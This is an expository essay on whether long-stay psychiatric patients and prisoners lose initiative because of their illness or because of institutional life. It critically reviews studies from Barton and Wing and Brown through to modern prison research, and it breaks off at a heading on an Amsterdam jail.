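Schizophrenia is the most obvious alternative explanation, because its negative symptoms look much like institutional neurosis. Depression is another, since a depressed person may sit all day, stop washing and see no future. Staff on a crowded ward may think an old person who does this is merely senile. In 1952 three experienced British psychiatrists defended overcrowding by saying that it affected senile patients least. They did not explain how they knew, and some of those quiet patients may have had treatable depression.

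Drugs can also cause symptoms that look like institutional neurosis. Paraldehyde and other sedatives make people slow and sleepy. Neuroleptics, introduced for schizophrenia in the 1950s, can also stiffen the muscles, flatten facial expression and produce a shuffling walk, so a doctor who noticed the gait Barton described might have been looking at a side effect. Barton added to the confusion by listing drugs among the causes of institutional neurosis, because a patient whose only problem was too high a dose would then count as having it. But neuroleptics can't be the whole explanation, since Myerson wrote about "prison stupor" in 1939, before they existed.

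A psychiatrist in Malaysia tried to measure all this. Tan (1979), in *Institutional Neurosis*, interviewed 50 men and 50 women picked at random from the long-stay wards of Hospital Bahagia, where they had lived for an average of about 19 years. He rated each of them on Barton's features:

- 96 percent were resigned to things going on as they were
- 93 percent had lost their individuality
- 91 percent were submissive
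- 90 percent had lost interest in the future
- 63 percent were apathetic
- 31 percent had let their personal habits deteriorate
- nobody had the posture and gait to a severe degree, which Tan thought might be due to the daily evening walk

Only 33 of the 100 patients were taking neuroleptics. Even if all 33 were submissive, that leaves 58 who were submissive and not on the drugs. Some may have taken them earlier, or taken other sedatives, but current neuroleptic treatment can't account for most of what Tan saw.

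The illness is harder to rule out. Seventy-three of the patients had schizophrenia, and Tan conceded that he could not check whether the syndrome was separate from it. He reports that 31 did not know their own names. Institutional neurosis is supposed to leave a person's grasp of reality intact, so these patients presumably also had something else wrong, unless they would not answer.

Tan also looked at whether Barton's factors were linked to the severity of the syndrome. Patients with fewer activities tended to have more severe cases, as did women without possessions. Among the women, 11 of the 23 milder cases owned something, compared with only one of the 27 severe cases. Neither abuse, which 30 patients reported, nor length of stay was clearly linked to severity, but age and schooling were among the men.

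Tan's scoring produces some of the link between severity and idleness, which weakens it as support for Barton. His cutoff for a severe case works out to at least five of the seven features. Nearly everyone had the same four, so apathy or neglected habits mostly separated severe cases from milder ones. But his list of activities included making one's own bed and bathing without help, and a patient who neglects himself will do fewer of these things almost by definition. Staff may also have given jobs to the patients who seemed able to do them.

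The lack of a link with length of stay is a problem for Barton's account if the harm builds up year by year. However, every patient in the sample had already stayed at least two years, so most of the harm could have happened before the period Tan's comparison covers.

Patients' opinions were also hard to interpret. More than half said they were happy with the ward, although its toilets had no doors and it smelled of urine. About half denied that there were too many regulations, and the rest did not answer. Tan suggested that the denials might be a sign of submissiveness. That may be true, but it means that Barton's account would be supported whether or not patients complained about the rules.

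### Patients who stayed and patients who left

A better test compares people with schizophrenia who stayed in the hospital with those who left. If the hospital causes much of the apathy, those who stayed should have more of it.

Johnstone, Owens and colleagues (1981), in *Institutionalization and the Defects of Schizophrenia*, traced 120 patients five to nine years after discharge and compared them with 510 inpatients from an earlier study. Once they had allowed for age and for how long each person had been ill, the two groups did not differ in positive symptoms, negative symptoms or behavior. The inpatients did worse only on cognitive tests. Johnstone and colleagues concluded that the deficits of chronic schizophrenia are part of the disease and that any effects of institutionalization are relatively small. (Chow and Priebe cite the study as finding no difference in cognitive deficits, which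 gets this part of the result the wrong way round.)

In a letter headed *Institutionalization and the defects of schizophrenia*, Katona (1982) pointed out that the information about inpatients' behavior came from nurses, while the information about discharged patients came from relatives. Johnstone and colleagues replied that in both cases an interviewer had filled in the form after talking to whoever regularly cared for the patient, which made the findings as comparable as possible. That is a fair reply, but a nurse who calls a man "fairly withdrawn" is probably comparing him with the rest of the ward, while his mother may be comparing him with his brother.

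Katona also thought the difference in cognition mattered more than Johnstone and colleagues allowed. It was so large that it was very unlikely to be due to chance, and he suspected that the inpatients were the people who had been too disabled to leave. Johnstone and colleagues replied that their paper had discussed three possible explanations. The inpatients might have been less able before they fell ill, the illness might have impaired them early on and so prevented their discharge, or institutional care might have harmed them later.

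Johnstone and colleagues' best argument was that doctors had selected the discharged patients as fit to live outside, so those patients should have been doing better than the inpatients at some stage. By the time of the study, they had lost that advantage in everything except cognition. If years on a ward had been making the inpatients steadily worse, the gap should have widened rather than closed.

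This is substantial evidence against the idea that long-stay hospitals caused most of the negative symptoms. The reply's claim that the defects of chronic schizophrenia "are not due to institutionalization" goes further than the evidence, since the original paper reported "relatively small" effects. There are a few reasons for caution.

The discharged patients had all been in a hospital too, and some of the damage could have happened there. Adjusting for length of illness may also have hidden some of the hospital's effect. A man who fell ill at twenty and has been on a ward ever since has been ill for as long as he has been in the hospital, so adjusting for one partly adjusts for the other. The comparison covered symptoms, behavior, cognition and neurological signs, but not some of the most distinctive features of Barton's description, such as resignation and a loss of interest in life outside.

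The comparison is also between hospitals and other places to live, so it doesn't show that Barton's factors are harmless. A discharged patient may have faced most of them at home too.

### Gruenberg and the overprotected patient

In 1967 the American psychiatrist Ernest Gruenberg offered a theory that fits this possibility. He linked institutionalization to what he called social breakdown syndrome, in which a person stops performing his normal roles and loses, to some degree, his place in his family and community. Chow and Priebe note that the syndrome's features resemble negative symptoms. Gruenberg thought it could follow from any treatment that takes people out of their usual social surroundings, including a long hospital stay or excessive protection by staff or the patient's family.

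He described seven stages. In the last, the patient accepts that he is chronically sick and identifies with the other sick people, which Gruenberg compared with Goffman's "conversion". In this account, the patient's beliefs about himself contribute to the process. A man who believes he is a permanent invalid may stop trying to cook or look for work, even if his symptoms would allow it.

This theory could explain why the inpatients and outpatients in the Johnstone study were alike, since both groups would have had similar experiences. For example, a nurse might run an inpatient's day while a worried mother runs an outpatient's, with neither man working or expecting to work. Gruenberg's idea also addresses control more directly than most of Barton's factors do, because overprotection usually means that someone kind makes decisions the patient could make himself.

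If hospitals and families can both cause social breakdown, the theory becomes hard to refute, because finding breakdown in both places proves nothing about schizophrenia. Testing it would require comparing patients whose families took over with patients whose families left them to manage, and the Johnstone study did not do this.

Some evidence suggests that the condition persists after people leave the hospital. Liberakis studied patients in boarding homes as well as hospital wards for a 1981 Canadian thesis. According to Chow and Priebe, the work suggests that boarding-home residents can show the same impoverishment of feeling, thought, initiative and social activity. People with little education, low intelligence, or difficulties with hearing, speech, walking or using their hands may be more vulnerable. Tan also found that severe cases were more common among patients who had never been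 to school (51 of 79) than among those who had (8 of 21). But schizophrenia or an intellectual disability can cut schooling short, so poor education may only indicate who was most impaired to begin with.

### People without a psychosis

Barton's case would be stronger if people who have never had a psychosis developed the same syndrome. Jha says that hermits, some housewives and old-age pensioners living alone probably have similar symptoms, but he gives no figures. A hermit decides when to get up and whether to leave, so if he becomes apathetic, then isolation can cause apathy without any loss of choice. Much the same may be true of a lonely pensioner, although poverty or difficulty walking might limit her choices.

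Prisoners are a more useful comparison, since most of them don't have schizophrenia and prisons do take away their control.

### How far the two can be separated

It was often impossible to say how much of a long-stay patient's condition came from the illness. Apathy and neglected habits are the least useful signs, because schizophrenia, depression, sedation and an empty day can all produce them. Submissiveness, resignation and fear of leaving are more useful, because they are not core symptoms of schizophrenia and a person could easily learn them in a place where asking for things achieves nothing. But even these may be reasonable responses to a patient's situation. Of Tan's patients, 39 said they were afraid of leaving the security of the hospital, and after nineteen years with almost no visitors, many of them had nobody to go to.

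Barton's syndrome is therefore more useful as a list of things to put right on a ward than as a diagnosis. Tan had to make up his own rule for which cases were severe, and he called part of the scoring arbitrary. Reducing a sedative, finding a patient some work and stopping an attendant from bullying him are all worth doing whatever the right diagnosis is.

It may also be slightly wrong to ask whether the cause is the illness or the institution. Tan describes a scheme from the British researchers John Wing and George Brown, who divided patients' handicaps into those they had before they fell ill, those that belong to the illness, and those that build up from their own and other people's reactions to it. Barton's syndrome belongs mostly in the last group. But Wing and Brown thought that surroundings could also affect the illness itself, so that too little stimulation made withdrawal worse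 and too much brought on delusions and hallucinations. A patient's silence could then be a symptom of schizophrenia and still lessen on a livelier ward. Finding out whether it does requires following the same patients while the ward changes, as Wing and Brown did in three English hospitals.

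## What in hospital life made long-stay patients decline?

Wing, a psychiatrist, and Brown, a sociologist, both at a Medical Research Council unit in London, looked for hospitals that treated similar patients differently. In 1960 they surveyed women with schizophrenia at Netherne in Surrey, Mapperley in Nottingham and Barton's hospital, Severalls. All the women were under sixty and had been in the hospital for at least two years. In *Social Treatment of Chronic Schizophrenia*, Wing and Brown (1961) called this kind of comparison "a preliminary experiment". If the women had been similar on admission, and those on the barer wards were now worse, the wards might be the reason.

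### What Wing and Brown measured

They scored how far each ward restricted patients' routine choices, on a scale with a maximum of 61 points. In *Institutionalisation and schizophrenia in Japan*, Oshima, Mino and Inomata (2003) later adapted the scale for Japanese hospitals, with items on whether patients could look after their own pocket money, whether the bathroom opened more than twice a week, whether staff served supper before five in the afternoon, and how many everyday belongings the ward prohibited.

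Wing and Brown also used nurses' reports to draw up a time budget for each patient, covering her hours of work, occupational therapy and leisure, and the time she spent on the ward doing nothing. A researcher counted her personal possessions.

To measure the patient's condition, nurses rated her on eight items that added up to a social withdrawal score between 0 and 16, and on four items for socially embarrassing behavior. The researchers interviewed her and rated how flat her emotions were, how little she said, and whether she was deluded or incoherent.

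| | Netherne (hospital A) | Mapperley (hospital B) | Severalls (hospital C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the sample | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Ward restrictiveness, as a share of the maximum | 27% | 40% | 66% |
| Time on the ward doing nothing, per day | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Contact with the outside world (3–15) | 6.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Patients whom nurses would allow matches or a lighter | 79% | 27% | 21% |
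| Social withdrawal (0–16) | 2.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Socially embarrassing behavior (0–8) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Mute or almost mute at interview | 6% | 14% | 24% |

Of the three hospitals, Severalls had the strictest wards and gave patients the least to do, and its patients were the most withdrawn. Four times as many were mute as at Netherne. Csipke, Flach and colleagues (2013), in *Inpatient care 50 years after the process of deinstitutionalisation*, report that patients at two of the hospitals spent four or five hours a day off the ward, mostly working, while those at the third spent about one hour.

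Csipke and colleagues also report the study's correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Time spent doing nothing correlated at 0.63 with social withdrawal, 0.49 with flat emotion and 0.47 with saying little, but only 0.13 with incoherent speech and about zero with delusions. If the idle women had simply been the most severely ill, one would expect them to have been more deluded and incoherent too.

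However, some of this pattern may come from how the patients were measured. A woman who hardly speaks can't tell an interviewer about her delusions, so silent patients would seem to have fewer. Nurses supplied both the time budget and the withdrawal score, and a woman who sits alone all afternoon does badly on both. The correlations with flat emotion and little speech are better evidence because those ratings came from the interview.

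### A busy hospital with stricter rules

Netherne had fairly relaxed rules and fairly full days, while Severalls had stricter rules and emptier days. Comparing the two hospitals therefore can't show whether strict rules or empty days made patients decline.

Mapperley's patients were more withdrawn than Netherne's, with a withdrawal score about two-thirds of the way from Netherne's to Severalls'. Idleness alone doesn't explain the difference, because Mapperley's patients spent no more time doing nothing than Netherne's. They also had nearly as much contact with the outside world, but they lived on stricter wards.

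This points toward restriction, but only weakly. Fourteen percent of 73 is about ten mute women, compared with six at Netherne, and a difference that small could be chance. The three hospitals also had only three combinations of rules and activity, and none had both relaxed rules and empty days, which would have shown the effect of idleness without much restriction.

Anything else that set Mapperley apart from Netherne could also explain the difference. For example, nurses at Mapperley would trust only 27 percent of their patients with matches, which is close to the figure at Severalls and far below Netherne's. The nurses' low expectations may have discouraged patients, or may have been accurate. Mapperley's patients also behaved in embarrassing ways more often than Netherne's, which might lead any staff to tighten the rules. But Severalls had much stricter wards than Mapperley, even though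 such behavior was about as rare there as at Netherne, so strict rules were not just a response to patients' behavior.

### Did the hospitals have similar patients?

English mental hospitals took most of their patients from a fixed catchment area, so which hospital a woman entered depended more on her address than on her symptoms. Wing and Brown's *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia* (1970) also checks the samples against each other and compares the occupations of the patients' fathers. Age and length of stay did not differ significantly between the hospitals, though Mapperley had somewhat more women in their fifties and more who had stayed over 21 years. The analysis allows for this.

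Discharges are harder to allow for. *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia* records that Mapperley had 940 beds at the end of 1959 and had reduced its numbers by 300 over the previous eight years. If its doctors had sent home the least disabled patients, as most doctors would, the women left behind would have been more withdrawn than average whatever the wards were like. Unless Netherne had been discharging people at a similar rate, this could explain Mapperley's worse scores even if its rules had no effect. Matching patients by age and length of stay doesn't solve the problem, because two women of fifty who have been in the hospital for twenty years may differ greatly in how ill they are.

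### Wanting to leave

Wing used "institutionalism" to mean a patient's gradual loss of interest in life outside the hospital. He and Brown recorded how each female patient felt about being discharged, which depended heavily on how long she had been in the hospital.

| Time in the hospital | Women | Had some desire to leave | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 years | 93 | 32 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 102 | 19 | 19% |
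| 21 years or more | 78 | 4 | 5% |

Wing (1970), in *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals*, reports that patients' attitudes grew worse the longer they stayed, whatever their age or clinical condition. He thought this acquiescence "lies at the very heart of institutionalism".

The table compares three groups of women on one occasion, so the differences down the last column do not show that any of them changed her mind.

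The same figures could arise even if nobody became institutionalized. Of the 93 women in the top row, 32 want to leave and 61 do not. If the hospital discharges only women who want to go, and 18 of them leave over the next ten years, 14 of the remaining 75 will want to leave, or 19 percent. If another 11 leave in the decade after that, 3 of the remaining 64 will want to leave, or 5 percent. These are the percentages in the table.

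The calculation requires the hospital to discharge most of the willing women in each decade, including 11 out of 14 who had already been there for more than ten years. That seems like a lot, so some women probably did lose the wish to leave. But each woman's wish to leave could have declined much less than the table suggests. The women in the bottom row had also all entered the hospital by 1939, and may have expected from the start to stay for life.

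Wing (1962) had found a similar pattern among men with schizophrenia at two London hospitals. Men who had stayed longer viewed discharge less favorably, even after he allowed for their age and type of symptoms. But their symptoms were no worse, and their behavior on the ward differed on only one item. He had left out men who had stayed less than two years, so he could not rule out an early decline that then leveled off.

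Institutionalization is hard to explain as one condition with one cause. Barton put apathy and resignation in the same syndrome, but in Wing's data resignation was associated with years in the hospital and apathy mostly was not. In the three hospitals, apathy seemed to depend more on conditions on the ward. A livelier ward might therefore get a woman talking again without making her want to go home.

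### Following the same women

Wing and Brown went back to Mapperley and Severalls in 1962 and to all three hospitals in 1964, and collected a last round of data in January 1968. They interviewed every patient who was still there and repeated the measurements. This is a much better test than the original comparison because it compares each woman with herself at an earlier visit. A woman who had been more disabled than other patients from the beginning would have been so at both visits.

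Researchers who hope to see improvement may see it even when there is none. Wing (1970), in *Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964*, describes how the investigators tried to prevent this. A different nurse usually gave the information about each patient, a different person counted her possessions, and the investigators did not look at their old notes before making new ones. He admits that they could sometimes remember roughly what they had recorded before, particularly by the third visit.

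They had predicted that if conditions improved, flat emotion, silence and withdrawal would improve too, most of all in the women whose own surroundings had changed. They expected delusions and incoherence to improve less, and attitudes to discharge to stay about the same on balance. They also predicted that the improvement would not depend on changes in patients' phenothiazines, the main neuroleptic drugs of the time.

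Between 1960 and 1964, life became less bare at all three hospitals and patients' negative symptoms lessened. According to Csipke and colleagues, the best predictor of a patient's improvement was that she spent less time doing nothing. This is the study's strongest evidence that idleness did some of the harm. The follow-up may understate the improvement, since women who got well enough to go home were no longer there to interview.

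However, it doesn't settle whether patients' activity or their symptoms changed first. A woman who is starting to recover will find more to do, and a nurse who needs help in the laundry will pick the patient who has begun to talk. The visits were at least two years apart, so the researchers could see that activity and symptoms had changed together but would have had trouble telling in what order.

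Wing and Brown were fairly confident all the same. Wing (1970), in *Institutionalism and schizophrenia*, concludes that the environment produced "a substantial proportion, though by no means all" of long-stay patients' morbidity (their symptoms and disabilities). He also suspected that hospital reform might eventually stop. Curson, Pantelis and colleagues (1992), in *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on*, write that the same research found a weak causal relationship in some of the patients. Their wording seems closer to what the follow-up can support. The effect appears in only some patients, and causation may partly run in the opposite direction. This is evidence against the view that the illness explains everything, but it leaves most of the decline unexplained.

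### A fourth hospital

Curson and colleagues repeated the survey in 1990 with long-stay patients at Horton, a mental hospital in Epsom, using Wing and Brown's instruments. Four-fifths of the patients did nothing for more than five hours a day. They were idler than the patients at Severalls had been in 1960, although Horton now had far more nurses per patient.

Horton's patients were no more severely ill overall than the 1960 patients, though they should have been much worse if idleness causes withdrawal. The link between bare surroundings and negative symptoms was also much weaker. In the study's figures, reprinted by Oshima and colleagues, Horton's withdrawal score was 3.6, well below the 5.4 at Severalls, and only 6 percent of Horton's patients were mute or almost mute. But 34 percent had severely flat emotion with only moderate speech problems, compared with between 2 and 9 percent in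 1960. The symptoms had changed in kind, so patients at Horton were not simply better off.

The weaker link that Curson and colleagues found is only limited evidence against Wing and Brown's theory. When nearly everyone in a hospital is idle, idleness varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. Similarly, a survey of people who all smoke forty cigarettes a day would show little link between smoking and lung disease. Curson and colleagues also studied only one hospital, while Wing and Brown compared three contrasting ones.

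The low rate of muteness at Horton is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on a correlation. Thirty years of drug treatment may have helped keep it low. Horton's patients also scored about the same as Mapperley's for contact with the outside world, and more than twice as high as those at Severalls. If contact protects people against some of the effects of having little to do, isolation may have caused part of the harm that seems, from Wing and Brown's results, to come from idleness.

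Wing had found that reluctance to leave increased with length of stay. This was not the case at Horton, but Oshima and colleagues found the same relation in a far larger sample of 2,758 patients with schizophrenia in 139 Japanese hospitals, where the average stay was 13.5 years. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.25 among patients who met Wing and Brown's original criteria. That makes Wing's result more believable, but length of stay accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in attitudes. About a third of the Japanese patients still wanted to leave.

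### Idle time in later studies

Long-stay wards like those are now rare in Britain, but patients on short-stay wards also have little to do. Csipke and colleagues interviewed 116 patients on eight acute wards in London, where half the patients had been in the hospital for less than seven weeks. The patients interviewed took part in organized group activities for an average of three and a half hours a week, and over a quarter had taken part in none. Csipke and colleagues say this is less than at the least active of the three hospitals in 1960. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the modern wards because the modern figure leaves out patients' informal leisure with one another.

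The number of activities a patient attended did not correlate with negative symptoms, but patients who attended none had an average negative symptom score of 14.3, against 11.6 for the others. Positive symptoms made no detectable difference to who took part, although staff often explain the lack of activities by saying that patients are too ill for them. Seven weeks may be too short for idleness to have much effect, so the study is limited evidence about people who stay for years.

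D'Anna, Zarbo and colleagues (2023), in *Interplay between negative symptoms, time spent doing nothing, and negative emotions*, studied 618 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder at 37 Italian sites. About half lived in residential care and the rest were outpatients. Participants recorded their activities hour by hour on one working day and one Sunday. The researchers counted sleeping, staying in bed and "resting, doing nothing" between 7 a.m. and midnight as non-productive time, but not watching television.

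On working days, residents recorded 4.9 hours of idleness and outpatients 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Healthy volunteers recorded 1.1 hours. People with schizophrenia can evidently be idle for as much of the day at home as in an institution. The residents had noticeably worse negative symptoms than the outpatients, but because the two groups were about equally idle, something else must explain most of that gap. Residential homes may have taken in people who were already more ill. The homes also gave residents more drugs and may have restricted them more.

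People with more negative symptoms spent more time doing nothing, but the correlations were only 0.18 for residents and 0.13 for outpatients. At 0.18, idleness accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in symptoms, compared with 22 to 40 percent for the 1960 correlations. The link was clearest for lack of drive, which is nearly another name for the same behavior. Flat emotion, which had a correlation of 0.49 with idleness in 1960, now showed no relation to it.

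Part of the drop may come from cruder measurement. The survey covered only two days of each patient's life, patients filled in the forms themselves, and it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when everyone's days were unusual. Even so, it's hard to believe that these problems would almost erase an effect as large as the 1960 figures imply.

Idle time did go with feeling worse. A smaller group of the participants answered questions on a phone eight times a day for a week, rating how sad, tired and nervous they felt. Those who spent more time doing nothing reported more of these feelings, even after the researchers allowed for negative symptoms and for treatment with several antipsychotics. The link was clear among residents but weak among outpatients and healthy volunteers. It may partly run the other way, though, because tired people lie down more. Still, it suggests that patients may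 dislike an empty day even if it does not make them more withdrawn, which is a reason to give them something to do.

### Idleness or restriction?

At first, the evidence for idleness looks stronger than the evidence for restriction. Idleness was the best predictor of which patients improved between 1960 and 1964, while restriction has mostly shown weak effects. In the Japanese survey, negative symptoms correlated at only 0.13 to 0.16 with the restrictiveness of the ward, but at 0.28 to 0.58 with the number of things a patient owned and the nurses' opinion of what the patient could manage.

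But this comparison may understate the effect of ward rules. How a woman spends her afternoon, what she owns and what nurses think of her all depend partly on how ill she is, while the rules of the ward apply to her whether she is ill or not. For this reason, Oshima and colleagues regard restrictiveness as the most objective of their measures. Its correlation with symptoms is small, but less of that correlation is likely to be caused by the symptoms themselves. Ward rules are also poor predictors of which patients will improve, because patients on the same ward live under much the same rules. Idle time differs from patient to patient, so it is more likely to correlate with differences in their recovery, even if the rules matter just as much.

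Restriction also causes idleness. A patient who can't go out without permission, manage her own money or keep matches has fewer ways to fill an afternoon. If strict rules harm patients by leaving them with less to do, the harm will tend to appear in a statistical comparison as an effect of idleness, because idleness is the more immediate cause. Barton's fourteen-hour day would prevent that kind of harm, but not any harm that strict rules do to patients who are already busy.

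Of these hospitals, only Mapperley helps separate the effect of restriction from that of idleness, because its patients were as busy as Netherne's but lived on stricter wards. They were more withdrawn, but the discharges of the 1950s could also explain that. Idleness probably made long-stay patients somewhat more silent and withdrawn, and isolation may have contributed. Restriction may have had a separate effect, but these studies were poorly suited to detecting one. Experiments that give people more choice without giving them more to do would be a better test.

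The studies provide even less evidence about self-direction. Wing and Brown's scale covered the rules of daily life on the ward, and none of the three hospitals gave its long-stay patients real control over where they lived. If lacking that control did harm of its own, the most likely sign is the patients' fading wish to leave, which Wing did not expect better wards to restore. But a woman may also have stopped wanting to leave because she no longer had a home to go to. Because all the women had schizophrenia, their decline does not show how the same wards would have affected someone who was well.

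## Does prison make people unable to direct their own lives?

Most prisoners, unlike the women Wing and Brown studied, do not have a psychosis. *The Psychological Impact of Incarceration* (Haney, 2001) cites a survey of American prisoners in which 7.2 percent had a psychotic disorder and 4.2 percent a developmental disability. These rates are high compared with those outside prison, but nearly nine in ten prisoners had neither condition. If those prisoners also became apathetic, dependent and afraid to leave, schizophrenia could not be the reason.

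Studying prisoners removes the most awkward explanation for what happened to long-stay patients, but it introduces several others. Haney notes that a high percentage of prisoners experienced childhood trauma, such as poverty, neglect or abuse, and many had trouble controlling their impulses long before they were sentenced. Prisons are also violent.

### Clemmer's prisonization

Donald Clemmer was a sociologist who worked at the state prison in Menard, Illinois. In *The Prison Community* (1940) he used the word "prisonization" for the way prisoners take on the customs and outlook of the prison, much as immigrants take on those of a new country. He thought this happened to every prisoner to some degree. A new prisoner accepts a lowly position, learns how the place works, picks up the slang, and gets used to new ways of eating, dressing and sleeping. He comes to take it for granted that the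 prison will feed and house him, and he starts to want a good job there.

Some prisoners went further, joining a close group of fellow prisoners and living by its code. Clemmer expected this mostly of men with long sentences and few ties outside. But he believed that even the common changes, if they continued for many years, could make it almost impossible for a man to settle happily anywhere else. He was less worried about men who served only a year or so.

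Most of the items on Clemmer's list, such as learning slang, have little to do with losing control over one's life. But taking food and shelter for granted might make a man dependent, if he stops thinking of them as things he has to arrange.

### What Sykes thought prisoners lost

Clemmer described what prisoners pick up. Gresham Sykes, who studied the maximum-security prison at Trenton, New Jersey, described what they lose. In *The Society of Captives* (1958) he listed five deprivations, which criminologists still call the pains of imprisonment:

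- Liberty. Prisoners cannot leave, and they lose touch with family and friends.
- Goods and services. The prison meets their basic needs but provides few comforts.
- Heterosexual relationships. Men live for years without women.
- Autonomy. Staff control the details of the day.
- Security. Prisoners live among men who may rob or attack them.

At Trenton, officials decided when a man slept, what job he did and which way he walked to it. People outside prison obey plenty of rules too, but Sykes noticed that prisoners saw no point in many of theirs, and that officials often refused to explain them. For example, prisoners could not carry food from the mess hall back to their cells, and they had competing theories about why. Sykes thought officials kept quiet because a prisoner who got an explanation might decide it was a bad one and expect the rule to change. He argued that being controlled this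 closely, without explanation, threatened a prisoner's picture of himself as an adult by putting him back in the position of a helpless child. Goffman made the same argument about hospitals a few years later.

Goodstein, MacKenzie and Shotland (1984), in *Personal Control and Inmate Adjustment to Prison*, divided personal control into having choices, being able to affect what happens, and being able to predict it. Prisons mostly take away the first two. Meals come at the same time every day whatever the prisoner does, so his day is very predictable. But he may not know when he will be released or why a guard searched his cell.

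Prisoners still name the loss of autonomy as one of the worst parts of prison. Hulley, Crewe and Wright (2015), in *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment*, asked 294 men serving life sentences in England to rate 39 possible problems. "Having to follow other people's rules and orders" came fourth, behind missing somebody, worrying about people outside and losing the best years of their lives.

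Such ratings measure how much prisoners mind taking orders, not whether they have become unable to decide things for themselves. A man who hates taking orders presumably still wants to make his own decisions. Sykes's account therefore gives a reason to expect prisoners to suffer, but it does not establish whether that suffering makes them unable to decide for themselves.

### Does prison culture wear off, and where does it come from?

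In 1961 Stanton Wheeler tested Clemmer's idea that prisoners absorb more of the prison's culture the longer they stay. He gave men in an American reformatory hypothetical situations in which staff and fellow prisoners would want different things, and asked what they thought of each response. New arrivals often agreed with the staff, men in the middle of their sentences did so much less, and men with under six months left did so nearly as often as the new arrivals. Criminologists call this fall and recovery the U-shaped curve.

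Wheeler's result suggests that many prisoners adopt prison culture while it is useful and drop it when they start thinking about home. If the culture steadily replaced their old values, it would be strongest just before release. However, Wheeler compared different men at different stages. Men with short sentences spend little or no time in the middle stage, so his middle group probably contained more men with long sentences, who may have been more hostile to staff from the start.

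John Irwin and Donald Cressey (1962) questioned whether inmate culture came from the prison. Thieves already lived by a code of being loyal to one another, keeping calm and never informing, and they kept to it in prison. Another group, many of whom had grown up in institutions, competed for influence and scarce goods inside. A third group had ordinary values and kept out of the way. Criminologists call this the importation argument because it holds that prisoners bring much of their culture with them. For example, a man who will not talk to guards may already have been unwilling to talk to the police. Later researchers mostly accepted some of both accounts. Goodstein and Wright's *Inmate Adjustment to Prison* (1989) reviewed studies of both prison conditions and prisoners' own characteristics.

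### Taking on the culture and losing the ability to decide

Wheeler, Irwin and Cressey wrote about prisoners' values and loyalties. Whether prisoners can still run their own lives is a different question, but writers often use evidence about one as evidence about the other. Haney uses "prisonization" to mean both adopting other prisoners' rules about toughness and losing the ability to start anything without instructions.

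A prisoner can take on prison culture without losing his initiative, or the reverse. One man lends tobacco at interest, judges who will pay him back, and picks his allies carefully. He has taken on prison culture about as thoroughly as anyone can, and he makes risky decisions every day. Another man avoids the other prisoners, obeys every order, and thinks no further ahead than his next meal. He has taken on little of the culture, but he may have lost much of his initiative.

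In a 1979 study, Lynne Goodstein interviewed prisoners before and after their release. On the whole, the men who had adjusted best to prison, accepting the way it ran, fitting into its routine and holding its better jobs, had more trouble with the transition to life outside. She concluded that by rewarding men for compliance, the prison might be teaching them to depend on it.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people who comply with an institution do worse later, but it does not show that compliance is the cause. Prison staff tend to give the good jobs to men who have been there a long time, and those men may also have fewer friends and less work experience outside. A man with nobody waiting for him also has more reason to make himself comfortable in prison, like the inmates Goffman called "colonized."

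### Dependence on structure

Haney's review gives the fullest account of how prisoners might lose the ability to make decisions. At first, most people find it painful to give up making their own choices, and some never get used to it. Over time, it comes to seem more or less natural. In the last stage, some prisoners rely on staff to make their choices and on the timetable to organize their day.

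Haney also describes a kind of dependence that doctors treating long-stay patients wrote less about. Prison surrounds people with rules and punishes violations quickly, so prisoners may come to rely on outside limits to control their behavior. When those limits disappear, they may not know how to stop themselves from doing something harmful. He expects this to be worst in people who entered prison young, because they had developed little independent judgment beforehand.

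He thinks the damage may not show immediately. A man who goes from prison to a hostel with fixed mealtimes and a curfew may seem fine, then become unable to cope when several unexpected problems arise together.

Haney writes that the extreme form is rare, and that the psychological effects of prison vary from person to person and are often reversible. He also reports a consensus that most people who have served time in the best-run prisons leave with little or no permanent psychiatric disorder. His essay draws on other people's research and his own experience, and he does not estimate how many prisoners become dependent. In *The Making of an Inmate*, Cordilia interviewed 32 prisoners about how prison had affected them, and dependency was among the five effects they mentioned most often.

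Several of the other changes Haney describes come more from danger than from losing control over daily life. He cites a study of a maximum-security prison in Tennessee where over 40 percent of prisoners avoided certain areas, almost three-quarters had been forced to "get tough" with someone, and more than a quarter kept a weapon nearby. Men who live like that learn to hide their feelings and trust nobody. They would probably learn the same thing in a dangerous neighborhood, even if they controlled their own daily routines.

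### Prisoners who stayed much the same

*Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates* (Zamble and Porporino, 1988) reports interviews with 133 men in Ontario penitentiaries about their lives and problems before arrest and in prison. The men also filled in questionnaires about their emotions and thinking. Many were severely distressed at the start of their sentences. Most of them recovered, though some were still disturbed well into their sentences. The men's ways of coping with problems hardly changed, which Zamble and Porporino described as prison freezing the men "both behaviorally and developmentally".

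Zamble later reported on 25 long-term prisoners followed for more than seven years. They became less unhappy and less bored, their behavior generally improved, and he found no sign of general deterioration. Hulley and colleagues quote his explanation that people slowly get used to prison life because it is so constant.

Unlike many long-stay patients, these men did not become apathetic, even though they had lost nearly all self-direction for seven years. They spent more time working than doing anything else, and both their work and their visits increased over the years. Wing and Brown's patients declined most where they had little work and few visitors. The Canadian result therefore fits the view that idleness and isolation contributed more to apathy in hospitals than the loss of control did. However, the study followed only 25 men, and unlike most of the patients, they generally did not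 have schizophrenia, which may make people more vulnerable to the same treatment.

The studies are also better at measuring distress than dependence, and a prisoner who has stopped wanting to make decisions could feel better as a result. Barton's patients were resigned and submissive, but they might have reported little distress on a questionnaire. *A Longitudinal Study of Prison Adjustment* (1989), a review of Zamble and Porporino's book, describes prisoners living "day by day with passive acquiescence" while routine structured their lives.

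Being frozen can also be a serious harm. Suppose a man goes in at twenty, having never paid rent or kept a job for more than a few months, and comes out at forty exactly as capable as he was. He is now twenty years behind other men his age. An employer or a girlfriend may find it hard to tell him apart from someone whose abilities have decayed.

### Three months in an Amsterdam jail

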